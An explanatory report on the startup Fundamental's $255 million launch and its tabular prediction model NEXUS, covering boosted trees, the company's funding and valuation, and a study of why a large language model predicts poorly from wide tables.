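# Fundamental's $255 million launch and its tabular model NEXUS

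## What Fundamental announced and what it means to predict from a table

Fundamental is a San Francisco company that makes software for predicting business outcomes from tables of records. Its founders started it in October 2024 and ran it without publicity until 5 February 2026. In a press release that day, Fundamental (2026) announced $255 million in funding and a model named NEXUS. Most of the funding came from a round led by the investment firm Oak HC/FT. The company calls NEXUS a "Large Tabular Model". Its developers train such a model in advance on a very large number of tables, and users then apply it to their own. Fundamental also announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, whose customers can buy and deploy NEXUS from the dashboard where they already buy computing power and storage.

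The task that NEXUS performs is much older than the company. Tabular data is information in rows and columns, where each row is a case and each column a property of it. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the basic problem as filling in the missing values of one column from the values in the rest. A telephone company, say, might hold these records and want to know whether its newest case, customer 7, will cancel:

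| Customer | Months with the firm | Support tickets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | left |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | left |
| 4 | 18 | 1 | stayed |
| 5 | 24 | 0 | stayed |
| 6 | 30 | 1 | stayed |
| 7 | 10 | 4 | ? |

Months and tickets are features, the columns used to make a prediction. The outcome is the target, the column to predict. Because this target takes one of two fixed values, predicting it is a classification task. If the firm wanted to know how many dollars customer 7 will spend next year, the target would be a number and the task would be regression.

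The six rows with known outcomes are the training data. Before relying on a prediction for customer 7, the firm would want to try its method on test data, which are customers whose outcomes it knows but has kept out of training. Suppose it sets aside customer 3 and looks for a rule in the other five rows. Two simple rules fit all five. One puts the boundary halfway between 3 and 18 months, at 10.5, and predicts that anyone newer than that will leave. The other puts it halfway between 1 and 4 tickets, at 2.5, and predicts that anyone with more will leave. Customer 3 had 12 months and 3 tickets, and left, so the tickets rule is right and the months rule is wrong. Checking the rules on the five training rows couldn't have shown this difference, because both fit those rows perfectly. One test row is far too few, though. In an example from *Ensembles*, part of the manual for scikit-learn, a free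 library of prediction methods, a model trained on 2,000 rows is right about 90% of the time on separate test rows.

### Decision trees and gradient boosting

Both of those rules are the smallest possible decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. To build one, a program tries the possible cuts in every column, keeps the cut that best separates the outcomes, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups.

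With all six customers back in the training data, a cut between 2 and 3 months isolates one leaver but leaves the other two grouped with the three customers who stayed. A cut between 3 and 12 months leaves only one leaver on the wrong side. A cut at 15 months, halfway between 12 and 18, separates the two outcomes completely, so the search stops there. Customer 7 has been with the firm for 10 months and is therefore predicted to leave. A cut at 2 tickets separates the six rows equally well, so the program has to break the tie somehow. Customer 7 has four tickets and is predicted to leave under either cut.

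Real tables are never this clean, and one tree is usually too weak to be useful on them. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees. It builds the trees one at a time and fits each new one to the errors that remain after the earlier ones are combined.

In the six-customer example, 1 means a customer left and 0 means the customer stayed. The program starts by predicting the average, 0.5, for everyone, so its error is +0.5 for each customer who left and −0.5 for each who stayed. The first tree splits the customers at 15 months and stores the average error in each leaf, which is +0.5 on one side and −0.5 on the other. Adding those values in full would reproduce all six outcomes exactly, leaving no error for a second tree to correct. In practice, programs add only a fraction of each tree's values, called the learning rate. This guards against overfitting, which means matching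 quirks of the training rows that will not recur in other data. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper behind one of the most popular boosting programs, explains that this shrinkage leaves room for later trees to improve the model.

With a learning rate of one half, which is high but keeps the numbers simple, the estimates after the first tree are 0.75 for the leavers and 0.25 for the others, leaving errors of +0.25 and −0.25. The second tree fits those errors, say, by splitting at 2 tickets. (XGBoost can also guard against overfitting by hiding some columns from a tree, so this tree may have had only the tickets column.) Adding half of its correction moves the estimates to 0.875 and 0.125.

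| | Start | After tree 1 (months) | After tree 2 (tickets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers 1–3, who left | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Customers 4–6, who stayed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Customer 7 (10 months, 4 tickets) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Another new customer (10 months, 0 tickets) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The last row shows why a second tree is useful. The two trees divide the customers in the training rows identically, but for a fairly new customer who has never complained, one tree raises the prediction and the other lowers it, so the sum falls in between. XGBoost's own tutorial, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, likewise says that the two trees in its example complement each other.

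For a yes-or-no target, the usual programs do this sum on a different scale. The trees add up to a score F, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−F) turns the score into a probability, so that a score of 0 means 0.5. The program then needs two numbers for each row: g = p − y, where y is the true outcome (1 or 0), and h = p(1 − p). These are the slope and the curvature of the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. If G and H are the sums of g and h over the rows in a leaf, the value that Chen and Guestrin's method stores there is

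w = −G / (H + λ)

where λ is a constant that pulls all leaf values towards zero. At the start every p is 0.5, so each of the three leavers contributes g = −0.5 and h = 0.25. With λ set to 1, their leaf gets 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86. Half of that raises the probability of leaving from 0.5 to 0.61, and the second tree raises it to 0.68. The climb is slower than in the simple version, mostly because of λ.

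The same quantities decide where to cut. With L and R marking the two sides of a cut, Chen and Guestrin measure its gain as

½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

where γ is a fixed charge for making the tree bigger. With γ at zero, the cut between 2 and 3 months scores 0.16, the cut between 3 and 12 scores 0.58 and the cut at 15 scores 1.29, which matches what the eye picks out. When a row has no value in the column that a test uses, the program sends the row to a default side, and it chooses that side from the training data as well.

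XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common boosted-tree programs. Chen and Guestrin found that 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015 used XGBoost. Hollmann and colleagues, who built a rival to these programs, acknowledge that boosted trees have dominated tabular data for 20 years.

### Where the columns come from

A telephone company normally keeps relational data, which means several tables linked by shared identifiers. One table has a row per customer, another has a row per support ticket, a third has a row per payment, and a customer number connects them. To make the six-customer table, somebody decided that the number of tickets might matter, counted them for each customer and put the totals in a column. They could have counted only the past month's tickets, or measured how long each one stayed open. Turning raw records by hand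 into columns that a prediction method can use is called feature engineering, and a boosted-tree program can choose only among the resulting columns.

*RelBench* (2024), a set of public prediction tasks on relational databases, provides one measurement of the labour. A data scientist solved the tasks under a fixed procedure: explore the data for at most four hours, list promising features, compute them with queries in SQL (the standard database language), and feed the finished table to a ready-made training script. A new task took 12.3 hours of human work on average. The figure was meant for comparison with RelBench's own neural-network method, which needed half an hour. A working project would probably take longer than 12.3 hours. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), a later benchmark paper, treats the exercise as a standardised reference and notes that data scientists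 normally refine their features after seeing how well the model performs.

Very little of this work carries over to a new question. The cut at 15 months and the values in the leaves were chosen to predict whether a customer will leave, and they are useless for predicting who will pay late or how much each customer will spend. For those predictions, the firm needs a different target column, probably different features, and a new round of training and testing. It can't use another firm's trees either. Hollmann and colleagues point out that the same value in two tables can stand for entirely unrelated things, whereas a word means much the same thing from one document to the next. A 4 is a number of complaints in this table but might be a chemical measurement in another.

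So firms usually build a separate model for each question. In *NeurIDA*, a paper on prediction inside databases, Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2026) say each task needs its own pipeline, the chain of steps from raw records to finished prediction, built from scratch. They blame this for the limited use of machine learning in business analysis. In a conference talk, *The foundation model revolution for tabular data*, Hutter (2026) says the traditional cycle often takes months for every new dataset. An engineer at Fundamental likewise says in a personal blog post, *large tabular models*, that each project takes a few months and the next one starts from scratch. Both work on the proposed replacement, Hutter as a co-author of the paper by Hollmann and colleagues. These estimates don't really conflict with the 12.3 hours in *RelBench*, since Hutter's includes tuning and maintaining the model, which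 the *RelBench* exercise left out.

### Foundation models, language models and tables

The proposed replacement is based on an idea from research on text and images. The 2021 Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that can then be adapted to a wide range of tasks. This initial training is called pretraining. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many tables so that a user can apply it to a new one, such as the table of six customers. Fundamental calls this kind of model a "Large Tabular Model".

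The best-known foundation models are large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text. An LLM can also attempt the customer question if someone writes the table out as text. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave the model all the training rows and all the rows to predict in a single message, and let it answer in one go (Garnelo works at Fundamental). An LLM processes text in tokens, small chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, so the row "12, 3, left" is perhaps six tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. Seven customers fit easily, but seven million would take about forty million tokens, enough for the limit to matter.

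Most LLMs are transformers. A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Its distinguishing feature is a step called attention, which calculates how much each part of the input should influence how the network processes the others. For customer 7, the network might draw most on customers 2 and 3, whose figures are the closest and who both left.

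In-context learning is predicting a new case from labelled examples in the input, without changing the model's weights. A boosting program builds a new set of trees from the six customers, and the firm then keeps and uses those trees. With in-context learning, the six customers are part of the input, and the same model can take a hospital's patients as its next input.

Unlike the order of words in a sentence, the order of a table's rows and columns also carries no meaning. Listing customer 6 first, or putting the tickets column to the left of the months column, would not change how likely customer 7 is to leave. A method is order-invariant if such shuffling doesn't change its predictions. Decision trees are order-invariant except when there are ties, like the one between the two cuts above. A model that reads a table as a string of text is not automatically order-invariant.

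### The company's pitch

Fundamental proposes to replace the many models that firms now build by hand with one pretrained model. The company says it trained NEXUS on billions of tabular datasets and that customers can connect it to their existing data systems, often with a single line of code. NEXUS takes in raw tables and works out their structure "without extensive feature engineering or manual training". Jeremy Fraenkel, the chief executive and a co-founder, told VentureBeat that companies otherwise have to hire many data scientists to clean and process their data, and to rebuild the pipelines "for every single use case".

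On this account, the telephone company would supply its records, mark the outcome column as the target and get a prediction for customer 7. To forecast spending, it would mark a different column and use the same model. SiliconANGLE's *Fundamental launches with $255M and an AI model optimized for tabular data* (2026) adds that NEXUS can interpret ambiguous entries by itself. For example, it can determine whether "Yellowstone" and "Yosemite" in a spreadsheet are national parks or conference rooms, so developers would not have to find and remove such entries by hand.

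Fraenkel also distinguishes NEXUS from the AI assistants now built into spreadsheet programs. He told VentureBeat that the assistants work on formulas, which are a kind of text, whereas NEXUS makes forecasts. Developers run it from Python code rather than a chat window, and its predictions go straight into their company's other software. A card issuer could use a prediction to decide whether a payment is fraudulent as the customer swipes the card.

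## The company, the investors and the $255 million

Fundamental raised $255 million in two rounds before its launch. The first was a seed round of $30 million. A seed round is usually a young company's first sale of shares to professional investors, who have little to judge beyond a team and a plan. The second was a $225 million Series A, the conventional name for the next round. Some sources mislabel the rounds. Simplify's *Fundamental*, a company profile on a job-search site, reproduces a TechBuzz AI headline that calls the whole $255 million a Series A. Startupim, a start-up database, labels the $225 million a seed round in one place and a Series A in another. The distinction matters because the two groups of investors bought their shares at very different prices.

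Oak HC/FT led the Series A. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, and the others join on those terms. Fundamental names four more firms: Valor Equity Partners, Battery Ventures, Hetz Ventures of Tel Aviv, and Salesforce Ventures, the business-software company's investment arm. It also names four angel investors, who invest their own money: Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity, Assaf Rappaport of the security company Wiz, Henrique Dubugras of the company-card issuer Brex, and Olivier Pomel of Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Fundamental did not disclose how much each investor put in or which of them had taken part in the seed round.

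At least one seed investor is missing from that list. The venture capital firm Headline says it invested at the seed stage, kept quiet about it while Fundamental was working out of public view, and invested again in the Series A. Startupim says Oak and Hetz led the seed round in October 2024. However, its figures for the company's total funding contradict each other, and Oak's account mentions only the Series A.

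### What the shares cost

Axios (2026) reported on launch day that the funding valued Fundamental at $1.4 billion post-money, which means including the new investment. If the Series A investors paid $225 million at that valuation, they own 225/1,400 of the company, or about 16.1%. This assumes that all the money bought new shares at a single price. Investors sometimes use part of a round to buy existing shares from founders or employees, often at a lower price, and that money goes to the sellers instead of the company.

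The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist gave a different valuation, $1.2 billion, in its launch-week report *Fundamental exits stealth as $1.2 billion unicorn*. (A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion.) Calcalist did not specify whether this was the pre-money or post-money value. If it were post-money, the new investors' share would be 18.75%. But $1.2 billion plus $225 million is $1.425 billion, which rounds to the Axios figure, so Calcalist's number was probably the pre-money value, though neither outlet confirms this.

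In May, Calcalist's *AI unicorn Fundamental expands Israel operations as it scales enterprise AI push* gave a third set of numbers, with a total of $275 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. The seed round was still $30 million, but the Series A had grown to $245 million. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum also used the $275 million total in July, according to a summary in AInauten's *Large Tabular Models Excel Where LLMs Fail*. If the pre-money value was $1.2 billion, adding the $245 million Series A gives $1.445 billion, and the same assumption accounts for the other two valuations.

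| Reading of the reports | Value before | New money | Value after | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 billion is post-money | $1,175m | $225m | $1,400m | 16.1% |
| $1.2 billion is post-money | $975m | $225m | $1,200m | 18.75% |
| $1.2 billion is pre-money | $1,200m | $225m | $1,425m | 15.8% |
| $1.2 billion is pre-money, larger round | $1,200m | $245m | $1,445m | 17.0% |

The extra $20 million may have come from investors who joined after the launch at the original price, but this is a guess, and Calcalist dates the whole $275 million to February. The company's announcement and Simplify's profile, which includes news up to October 2026, both give $255 million. The best figure for the valuation is $1.4 billion, because Axios explicitly described it as post-money.

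The seed investors got a much larger share of the company for their money. Gabriel Suissa, a co-founder, told Calcalist in May that Fundamental started with a valuation of $70 million, which people thought was too high. He said the valuation then rose twentyfold within a year, which fits the $1.4 billion. Suissa didn't say whether the $70 million included the $30 million of seed money. The seed investors received about 43% of the company (30/70) if it did, and 30% if it didn't, because the company would then have been worth $100 million after the round.

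The Series A reduced every existing shareholder's percentage stake. When new shares make up 16.1% of a company, a 30% stake shrinks to about 25%, and a 43% stake to about 36%. At the Series A price, the seed investors' shares would be worth about $353 million in the first case and $504 million in the second. Their investment would have grown roughly 12-fold or 17-fold, not 20-fold, because part of the rise in the valuation was the new cash. Any shares Fundamental issued to employees between the rounds would lower these returns. The gain is also unrealized, and its size is uncertain because shares in a private company are hard to sell and their price comes from a single negotiation.

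Suissa attributes the rise to customer contracts and to agreements with AWS and the German software company SAP. Fundamental announced no revenue figure with the funding, but it did announce several seven-figure contracts. Even ten contracts at the top of that range would total less than $100 million, a fourteenth of the valuation, so the investors were paying mainly for growth they expected later.

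### Founders and staff

Jeremy Fraenkel, the chief executive, founded the company with Suissa, whom Headline lists as chief operating officer. According to Oak, Fraenkel has a graduate degree in machine learning from the University of California, Berkeley, and previously worked at the bank JPMorgan and the hedge fund Bridgewater. The Times of Israel's *Big data AI startup will open Tel Aviv engineering hub* (2026) calls him a serial entrepreneur and lists only him and Suissa as founders.

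Sources differ on whether Marta Garnelo, who co-wrote the paper on language models and tables described earlier, is also a founder. Startupim calls her the chief science officer and doesn't include her among the founders. Salesforce Ventures lists her with Fraenkel and Suissa as the company's leadership. YesPress, a profile site and a weak source, calls her a co-founder who came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

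Fundamental's description of itself suggests that it regards Garnelo as a founder. It says that "DeepMind alumni" co-founded the company. Calcalist's launch report implies that Fraenkel is one of them, and YesPress lists DeepMind in his background, but Oak's account of his career leaves it out, even though it was written to impress. An October 2026 announcement that Simplify reproduces attributes the founding to alumni of JPMorgan, Bridgewater and DeepMind. Fraenkel used to work at JPMorgan and Bridgewater, so the mention of DeepMind most likely refers to Garnelo.

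Annie Lamont co-founded Oak HC/FT and is its managing partner. Photo captions in VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE wrongly call her a co-founder of Fundamental, but the VentureBeat article gives her correct position.

Headline also names Wojtek Czarnecki, Garnelo's co-author on that paper, as part of the company's technical core, along with Gaël Varoquaux, Ben Nachman and Alex Perez. It credits the group with experience in foundation models, tabular learning, causal inference (working out what causes what from data) and large AI systems. Because the company has a short history and one main product, the researchers are a large part of what the investors were paying for.

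VentureBeat reported a team of about 35 people in San Francisco at launch. By 19 May, the Times of Israel reported 70 employees, with offices in San Francisco and Barcelona and a small presence in Tel Aviv. The company may not quite have doubled in those three and a half months, because VentureBeat's figure could exclude staff elsewhere. Calcalist reported in February that Fundamental employed engineers in Israel, some of them from the AI company AI21 Labs, and in May it put the Israeli staff at about ten. Fundamental planned to open a Tel Aviv engineering centre on 2 June and hire dozens there by the end of the year. Startupim still lists 70 employees for August and September. YesPress lists 57 and Built In London's *Fundamental* lists 54, but both profiles are undated and probably describe an earlier month.

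Startupim reproduces an Israeli company register entry with an incorporation date of 15 October 2025. Fundamental was founded a year earlier, so the entry is presumably for a local subsidiary.

Fundamental said it would spend the new money on computing power, on installing NEXUS at more large companies, and on hiring in research, engineering and sales. If each of 70 employees cost $500,000 a year, the annual bill would be $35 million, and $255 million would cover staff costs alone for about seven years. The cost of training and running large models is the more obvious reason to raise so much. Headline says it expected the business to be "capital-intensive" from the start and to need several funding rounds, often close together.

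### Why Oak HC/FT invested

Oak HC/FT has invested in healthcare and financial technology since 2014. According to Fundamental's announcement, the firm has made more than 100 investments and manages over $7 billion. The whole Series A equals about 3% of that sum, and Oak supplied only part of the round.

On launch day, Oak explained its decision in *Unlocking the Power to Predict* (2026). It normally backs products made for a single industry, and it describes Fundamental as the start of a new focus on AI infrastructure that any industry can use. Oak still expects its own two fields to provide the first large uses, including fraud detection, credit decisions, sorting patients by risk and analysing insurance claims. It offers Fundamental its contacts in those industries and its knowledge of their regulations.

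Oak's argument begins with the size of the market. It says that more than 80% of business data is in tables, but cites no source. Even if the number is right, it measures the amount of data, not how much anyone would pay for predictions from it. For example, a factory can store billions of sensor readings that nobody needs to forecast.

Oak then argues that older methods such as XGBoost need a great deal of feature engineering and can't transfer what they learn from one table to another. The evidence described earlier, including the *RelBench* exercise, supports this part. But the weaknesses of the old method don't establish that NEXUS is better. For that, Oak would need to publish a comparison on the same data, and it offers no accuracy figures and names no customer. It says NEXUS provides "PhD-level insights" without describing any test of them. (Oak also calls the model a transformer,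 which conflicts with another account of its design.)

Oak treats the partnership with AWS as validation of the technology, but it is better evidence of expected demand for NEXUS than of the model's accuracy. AWS sells the computing power on which its customers run NEXUS, so it has a reason to offer the model even if a more accurate one is available. Dave Brown, an AWS vice-president, endorsed the partnership in Fundamental's announcement. Oak says the partnership spares customers the months that a large company usually takes to approve a new supplier, which could make it worth a lot commercially.

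Oak's remaining reasons concern people and timing. It praises Fraenkel for combining technical training with experience in finance, and notes that former DeepMind researchers lead the research team. Outsiders can check these careers, but Oak's claim that models of this kind have reached a "critical threshold" in research, data and customers' readiness is harder to check, because Oak gives no measure of any of the three. Oak also promises to help Fundamental "move beyond the pilot phase", which suggests at least some customers were still trying the product out.

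Headline makes a similar case, with the advantage of having watched the company between the two rounds. It says that by the Series A the technical direction had proved credible and customers had confirmed the need for such a model. Its specific evidence is the contracts, which it describes in almost the same words as the company's announcement, again without names or results. It also argues that well-known investors help an infrastructure company attract staff and win customers' trust. That is plausible as a sales strategy, but it makes the list of backers weak evidence about the model, because a famous name can reassure the next investor or customer without anyone having tested the model.

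Professional investors usually see private test results and contracts before committing this much money, so their decision is some evidence in the company's favor. But they also profit when other people think highly of the company. Their published statements make a reasonably solid case for the team and the sales channel, but readers have to take the model's accuracy on trust.

### Financing and leadership since the launch

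MUFG Innovation Partners, the venture arm of the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, became a shareholder in Fundamental in July 2026. A report reproduced by Simplify calls the investment strategic, which usually means that the investor wants to work with the company as well as earn a return. Fundamental had made Japan a priority market and was hiring there to sell to manufacturers, retailers and telecommunications companies. The report gives no amount or valuation, so the effect on the other shareholders is unknown. The investment can't explain the disputed $20 million, because Calcalist had published the higher total two months earlier.

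Simplify's profile still lists two funding rounds and places Fundamental at Series A. Fraenkel was still chief executive in October, when Fundamental announced a partnership with the sports and entertainment company AEG. The deal made Fundamental an official partner of the LA Galaxy football club and NEXUS the presenting sponsor of a pre-season tournament. Sponsors normally pay for such positions, so Fundamental has probably spent some of its money for sales on sports marketing.

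## Why language models predict poorly from tables

Most companies that might buy NEXUS already have an LLM, so Fundamental has to explain why they need another kind of model. At launch it gave three explanations, about numbers, column order and table size. In August 2026 one of its researchers co-wrote a paper that tested several such explanations and rejected the one about numbers.

### The explanations at launch

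Jeremy Fraenkel told VentureBeat that LLMs split numbers into pieces, as they do words. His example was 2.3, which becomes three tokens: a 2, a point and a 3. He thinks this makes a model lose the sense of how the numbers are distributed. A boosted-tree program treats 2.3 as a quantity and can compare it directly with 12.1. An LLM has to infer that 2.3 is smaller from two strings of characters, even though 2.3 starts with the larger digit.

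Fraenkel also said that the order of a table's columns shouldn't affect the prediction. Garnelo and Czarnecki argue in *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*, a 2025 white paper from Fundamental, that current LLM designs can't guarantee this, and that rewording the request can also change the prediction. Both points are probably right, but they explain less about why LLMs predict poorly than they seem to. A model can depend somewhat on column order and still predict well. The white paper acknowledges that TabICL, a model built for tables, isn't fully order-invariant, yet Garnelo and Czarnecki later count it among the models that excel at tabular tasks.

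Of the three problems, table size is the hardest to dispute. In its launch announcement, Fundamental blames "size and dimensionality constraints" (dimensionality is the number of columns). According to the white paper, the best LLMs could take in about a million tokens, too few for many of the tables on Kaggle, and company tables commonly have 10 million rows and 100 columns. In their August paper, Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a much smaller table, with 100,000 rows and 20 columns, would need 16 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, reading it once would cost $80. The company-sized table has 500 times as many values, so reading it once would cost $40,000, if a model could take it in at all.

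None of this explains why an LLM should do badly on a table that does fit, which is what the August paper investigates.

### A test on small tables

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. Each request contained three CSV files, which are plain text with values separated by commas: the features of the training rows, their outcomes, and the features of the test rows. Claude had to label all the test rows in one reply, without running code or using any other tools. Each reply was limited to 16,000 tokens and each request to 60 seconds, which left little room for long written calculations.

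The experiments used 19 small classification datasets, 17 of them well-known public ones and two artificial. Each dataset was split 25 times, with four fifths of the rows used for training and the rest for testing. Eight classical methods were run on the same splits for comparison. Three were versions of nearest neighbours, which gives a new row the most common label among the 1, 5 or 10 most similar training rows. The others were logistic regression (which uses a weighted sum of the columns), a random forest (which averages many separately grown trees), gradient boosting, AdaBoost (an older boosting method), and a Gaussian process (which gives nearby training rows more influence than distant ones). The comparison included no tabular foundation model, so the results can't show that NEXUS does any better.

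Many of the public datasets have appeared in textbooks and online tutorials for decades, so Claude might have memorised the answers during its training. One test for this removed every row of one class from a dataset's training rows, then asked for predictions on the removed rows. A method that learns only from the table can't predict a class it has never seen, and all eight classical methods scored zero. Claude reproduced the original labels almost perfectly for two datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers, and to a large extent for two more, on wine and banknotes.

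The paper excludes those four, along with four datasets on which no classical method could beat always choosing the most common class. That left 11 datasets, nine real and two artificial, none with more than 690 rows.

To average results across datasets, the paper uses the score

s = (a − m) / (b − m)

where a is the method's accuracy, m is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class, and b is the accuracy of the best classical method on the original data. If 60% of customers stay and the best method is right 90% of the time, a model with 72% accuracy scores 12/30, or 0.4. Claude's average on the 11 datasets was 0.42, with a raw accuracy of 64.3%. It had learned something from the tables, but less than half of what was there to learn.

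### Five possible causes

Overlap between classes, as when some departing customers look just like loyal ones, makes prediction harder for every method, but Claude still predicted poorly without it. One experiment shifted all the rows of one class in a straight line, in five steps, from a position where the two classes had the same average to one where they no longer overlapped. Once the classes were fully apart, every classical method succeeded, while Claude was only about 40% of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the majority class to full accuracy. Claude's score rose with separation at a fitted slope of 0.089, against 0.368 for logistic regression.

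The CSV format might also explain the poor predictions, because it lists a table row by row and so scatters each column through the text. To test this, the researchers added the correct answers as an extra column, for both the training and test rows, so Claude only had to find that column and copy it. Claude did so almost perfectly at most table widths, with up to 60 other columns present, which shows that an LLM can read down a column. But copying one column is much easier than combining thirty, so the format could still make real predictions worse.

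One experiment tested numeric precision by rounding every feature to one, four or eight decimal places. Shorter numbers use fewer tokens, and the average request was about 17,600 tokens, compared with about 32,900 in the overlap experiment on the same datasets. Claude's score had almost no correlation with the number of decimals (−0.02). The classical methods were unaffected as well, which means the rounding hadn't removed much useful information.

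Labeling too many rows at once might also have hurt Claude's predictions. An experiment tested this by splitting each set of test rows into halves and then quarters, and sending each part in a separate request with all the training rows. The average score was 0.422 with the full set, 0.412 with halves and 0.407 with quarters. A quarter still contained at least seven rows, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from asking about one customer at a time, but the scores showed no trend in that direction.

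The paper varied the remaining factor, the number of columns, with random projections, which replace a table's columns with random mixtures of them. In the telephone company's table, one new column might be 0.5 × months + 0.1 × tickets. Customer 1, with 2 months and 5 tickets, would get 1.5, and customer 5, with 24 months and no tickets, would get 12. Other columns use other random weights. Two such mixtures are normally enough to recover both original values, so any more make the table wider without adding information.

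The study tested versions of each of the 11 datasets with 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, up to the original number. The classical methods stayed level or improved as columns were added, since wider versions kept more of the original information. Claude got worse by about 0.009 per column. From about 16 columns upwards, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

A second experiment used 20 artificial datasets with only two real columns, expanded to as many as 64. This test is better controlled because every version of a dataset contains the same information. Claude's score again fell quickly, while the classical methods held steady or improved. Across all 31 datasets, Claude was the only one of the nine methods that got worse as columns were added.

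The pattern is convincing, though less tidy than the paper suggests. On the 11 main datasets, the correlation between width and Claude's score was −0.21, hardly stronger than the −0.17 in the copying experiment, which the paper describes as flat. The better evidence is the slope, which was more than four times as steep as in the copying experiment, and the contrast with the other methods. Random projections are also unusually hard for a language model, because they spread the useful information over every column. In a real table, one or two columns may be enough, as the tickets column was for the telephone company.

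Wider tables also make longer prompts, so prompt length could explain some of the poor predictions. The copying experiment is evidence against this, as is the rounding experiment, where much shorter prompts brought no improvement, but neither is conclusive. A direct test would remove rows as it added columns, to keep the prompt length constant.

### Numbers as tokens, reconsidered

In February, Fundamental's chief executive told the press that LLMs fail on tables because they split numbers into tokens. But in August, the company's own researcher listed numeric tokenisation in the paper as "practitioner folklore" and marked it as rejected. The paper's findings fit the announcement's point about dimensionality better, although the announcement referred to very large tables and the paper found that LLMs had trouble at 16 columns.

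Still, the rounding experiment doesn't quite test what Fraenkel said, because all three versions of the data left numbers split up. Rounding 2.3481 to 2.3 shortens the number, but 2.3 was his own example of a number in three pieces. A proper test would give each value as a single token, perhaps by sorting every column into a few dozen levels and using one symbol for each level, and compare the results with ordinary digits.

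Claude often predicted well from two columns, which is better evidence against him. If splitting a number destroyed its meaning, Claude should have failed there too. But a small misreading of each number might do little harm with two columns and a lot with sixty, so tokenisation could be part of the reason width matters. *TabFM-Auto*, a September paper from Google (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026), still lists coarse number tokenisation among the reasons LLMs predict poorly from tables, along with limited context and unreliable probabilities. The evidence suggests that long decimals aren't the problem, but the effect of splitting numbers at all hasn't been measured.

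The paper may also reflect its authors' commercial interests. Garnelo works for Fundamental, and the paper ends by recommending purpose-built tabular models, citing the company's white paper. It lists Czarnecki's affiliation as Voylab, but the investor Headline counts him among Fundamental's technical core. However, the paper describes its methods in detail, and its authors contradicted Fundamental's chief executive, which would be unusual in sales material.

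### Two columns and many columns

Garnelo and Czarnecki also tried to find out what Claude does when it succeeds. They used the 20 two-column datasets, whose classes form shapes such as spirals, rings and checkerboards. They gave Claude 60 labelled points and had it label a grid of 400 new ones, then compared the resulting map of predictions with those of 252 versions of classical methods.

The closest match was a Gaussian process, which agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, followed by nearest neighbours with a single neighbour, at 91.0%. With two columns, then, Claude predicts much as if it were looking for the closest known cases. Alibaba's LLM Qwen3-235B also most resembled distance-based methods. This was the only experiment that included a second LLM.

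On the main benchmark, the best match among the 252 agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. A perfect classifier, which would share none of Claude's mistakes, would have agreed with it almost as often, on the 64.3% of predictions that Claude got right across the 11 datasets.

Perhaps Claude uses an ordinary method but guesses more often as the table gets wider. The authors simulated this by replacing each classical prediction with the most common class, with probability

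z = 1/(1 + e^−(ad + b))

where d is the number of columns, and a and b are constants chosen to give the best match with Claude for each method. The improvement was at most 0.64 percentage points. The paper therefore identifies a condition under which Claude fails without explaining what goes wrong inside the model.

Asking Claude to explain its predictions doesn't help much either. In a separate experiment on the 20 two-column datasets, Claude was asked to predict 40 points, describe the rule behind its predictions, and write that rule as a formula so that the implied boundary could be drawn. In six cases both the predictions and the rule fitted the data. In four the predictions were good but the rule was wrong, and in the remaining ten both were wrong. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan couldn't rely on such an explanation. The ten failures also show that "works in two dimensions"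 is an overstatement.

The paper discloses most of its other limits. Its tables are tiny, and its main benchmark results come from one LLM. All the tasks are classification, so the results don't cover forecasts of spending or demand. The prompt contained a leftover sentence about "True" and "False" labels that made no sense for datasets with more than two classes. Newer LLMs also exist. Fu and colleagues were using Claude Opus 5 by September, and it may or may not fail at the same width.

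### Column names and extra training

The columns also had numbers instead of names, so Claude couldn't use anything it had learned about the world. An LLM can get a hint about who will leave from the heading "support tickets", but not from the heading "1".

*PHBench* (2026) has the same limitation. This benchmark tests predictions of which start-ups will raise a Series A round after presenting a product on the website Product Hunt. It gave LLMs only anonymous numerical signals, without product names or descriptions, and boosted trees won by a wide margin. The paper cites earlier research on medical data in which LLMs beat boosted trees when the column names were informative. Business tables usually have headings, though some are cryptic, so experiments on bare numbers probably understate how well an LLM could predict from such tables.

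Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of a particular task, can also help. In *BoostLLM* (2026), a small LLM fine-tuned on 128 labelled examples averaged 79.7 points across nine datasets, against 78.5 for XGBoost and 74.8 for the same LLM with an older fine-tuning method. The lead over XGBoost is narrow, and a firm with millions of customers has far more than 128 examples. *The Illusion of Generalization* (2026) questions the larger gains that some researchers report for LLMs adapted to tables, because these models still turn the table into text and have no built-in assumptions suited to tables.

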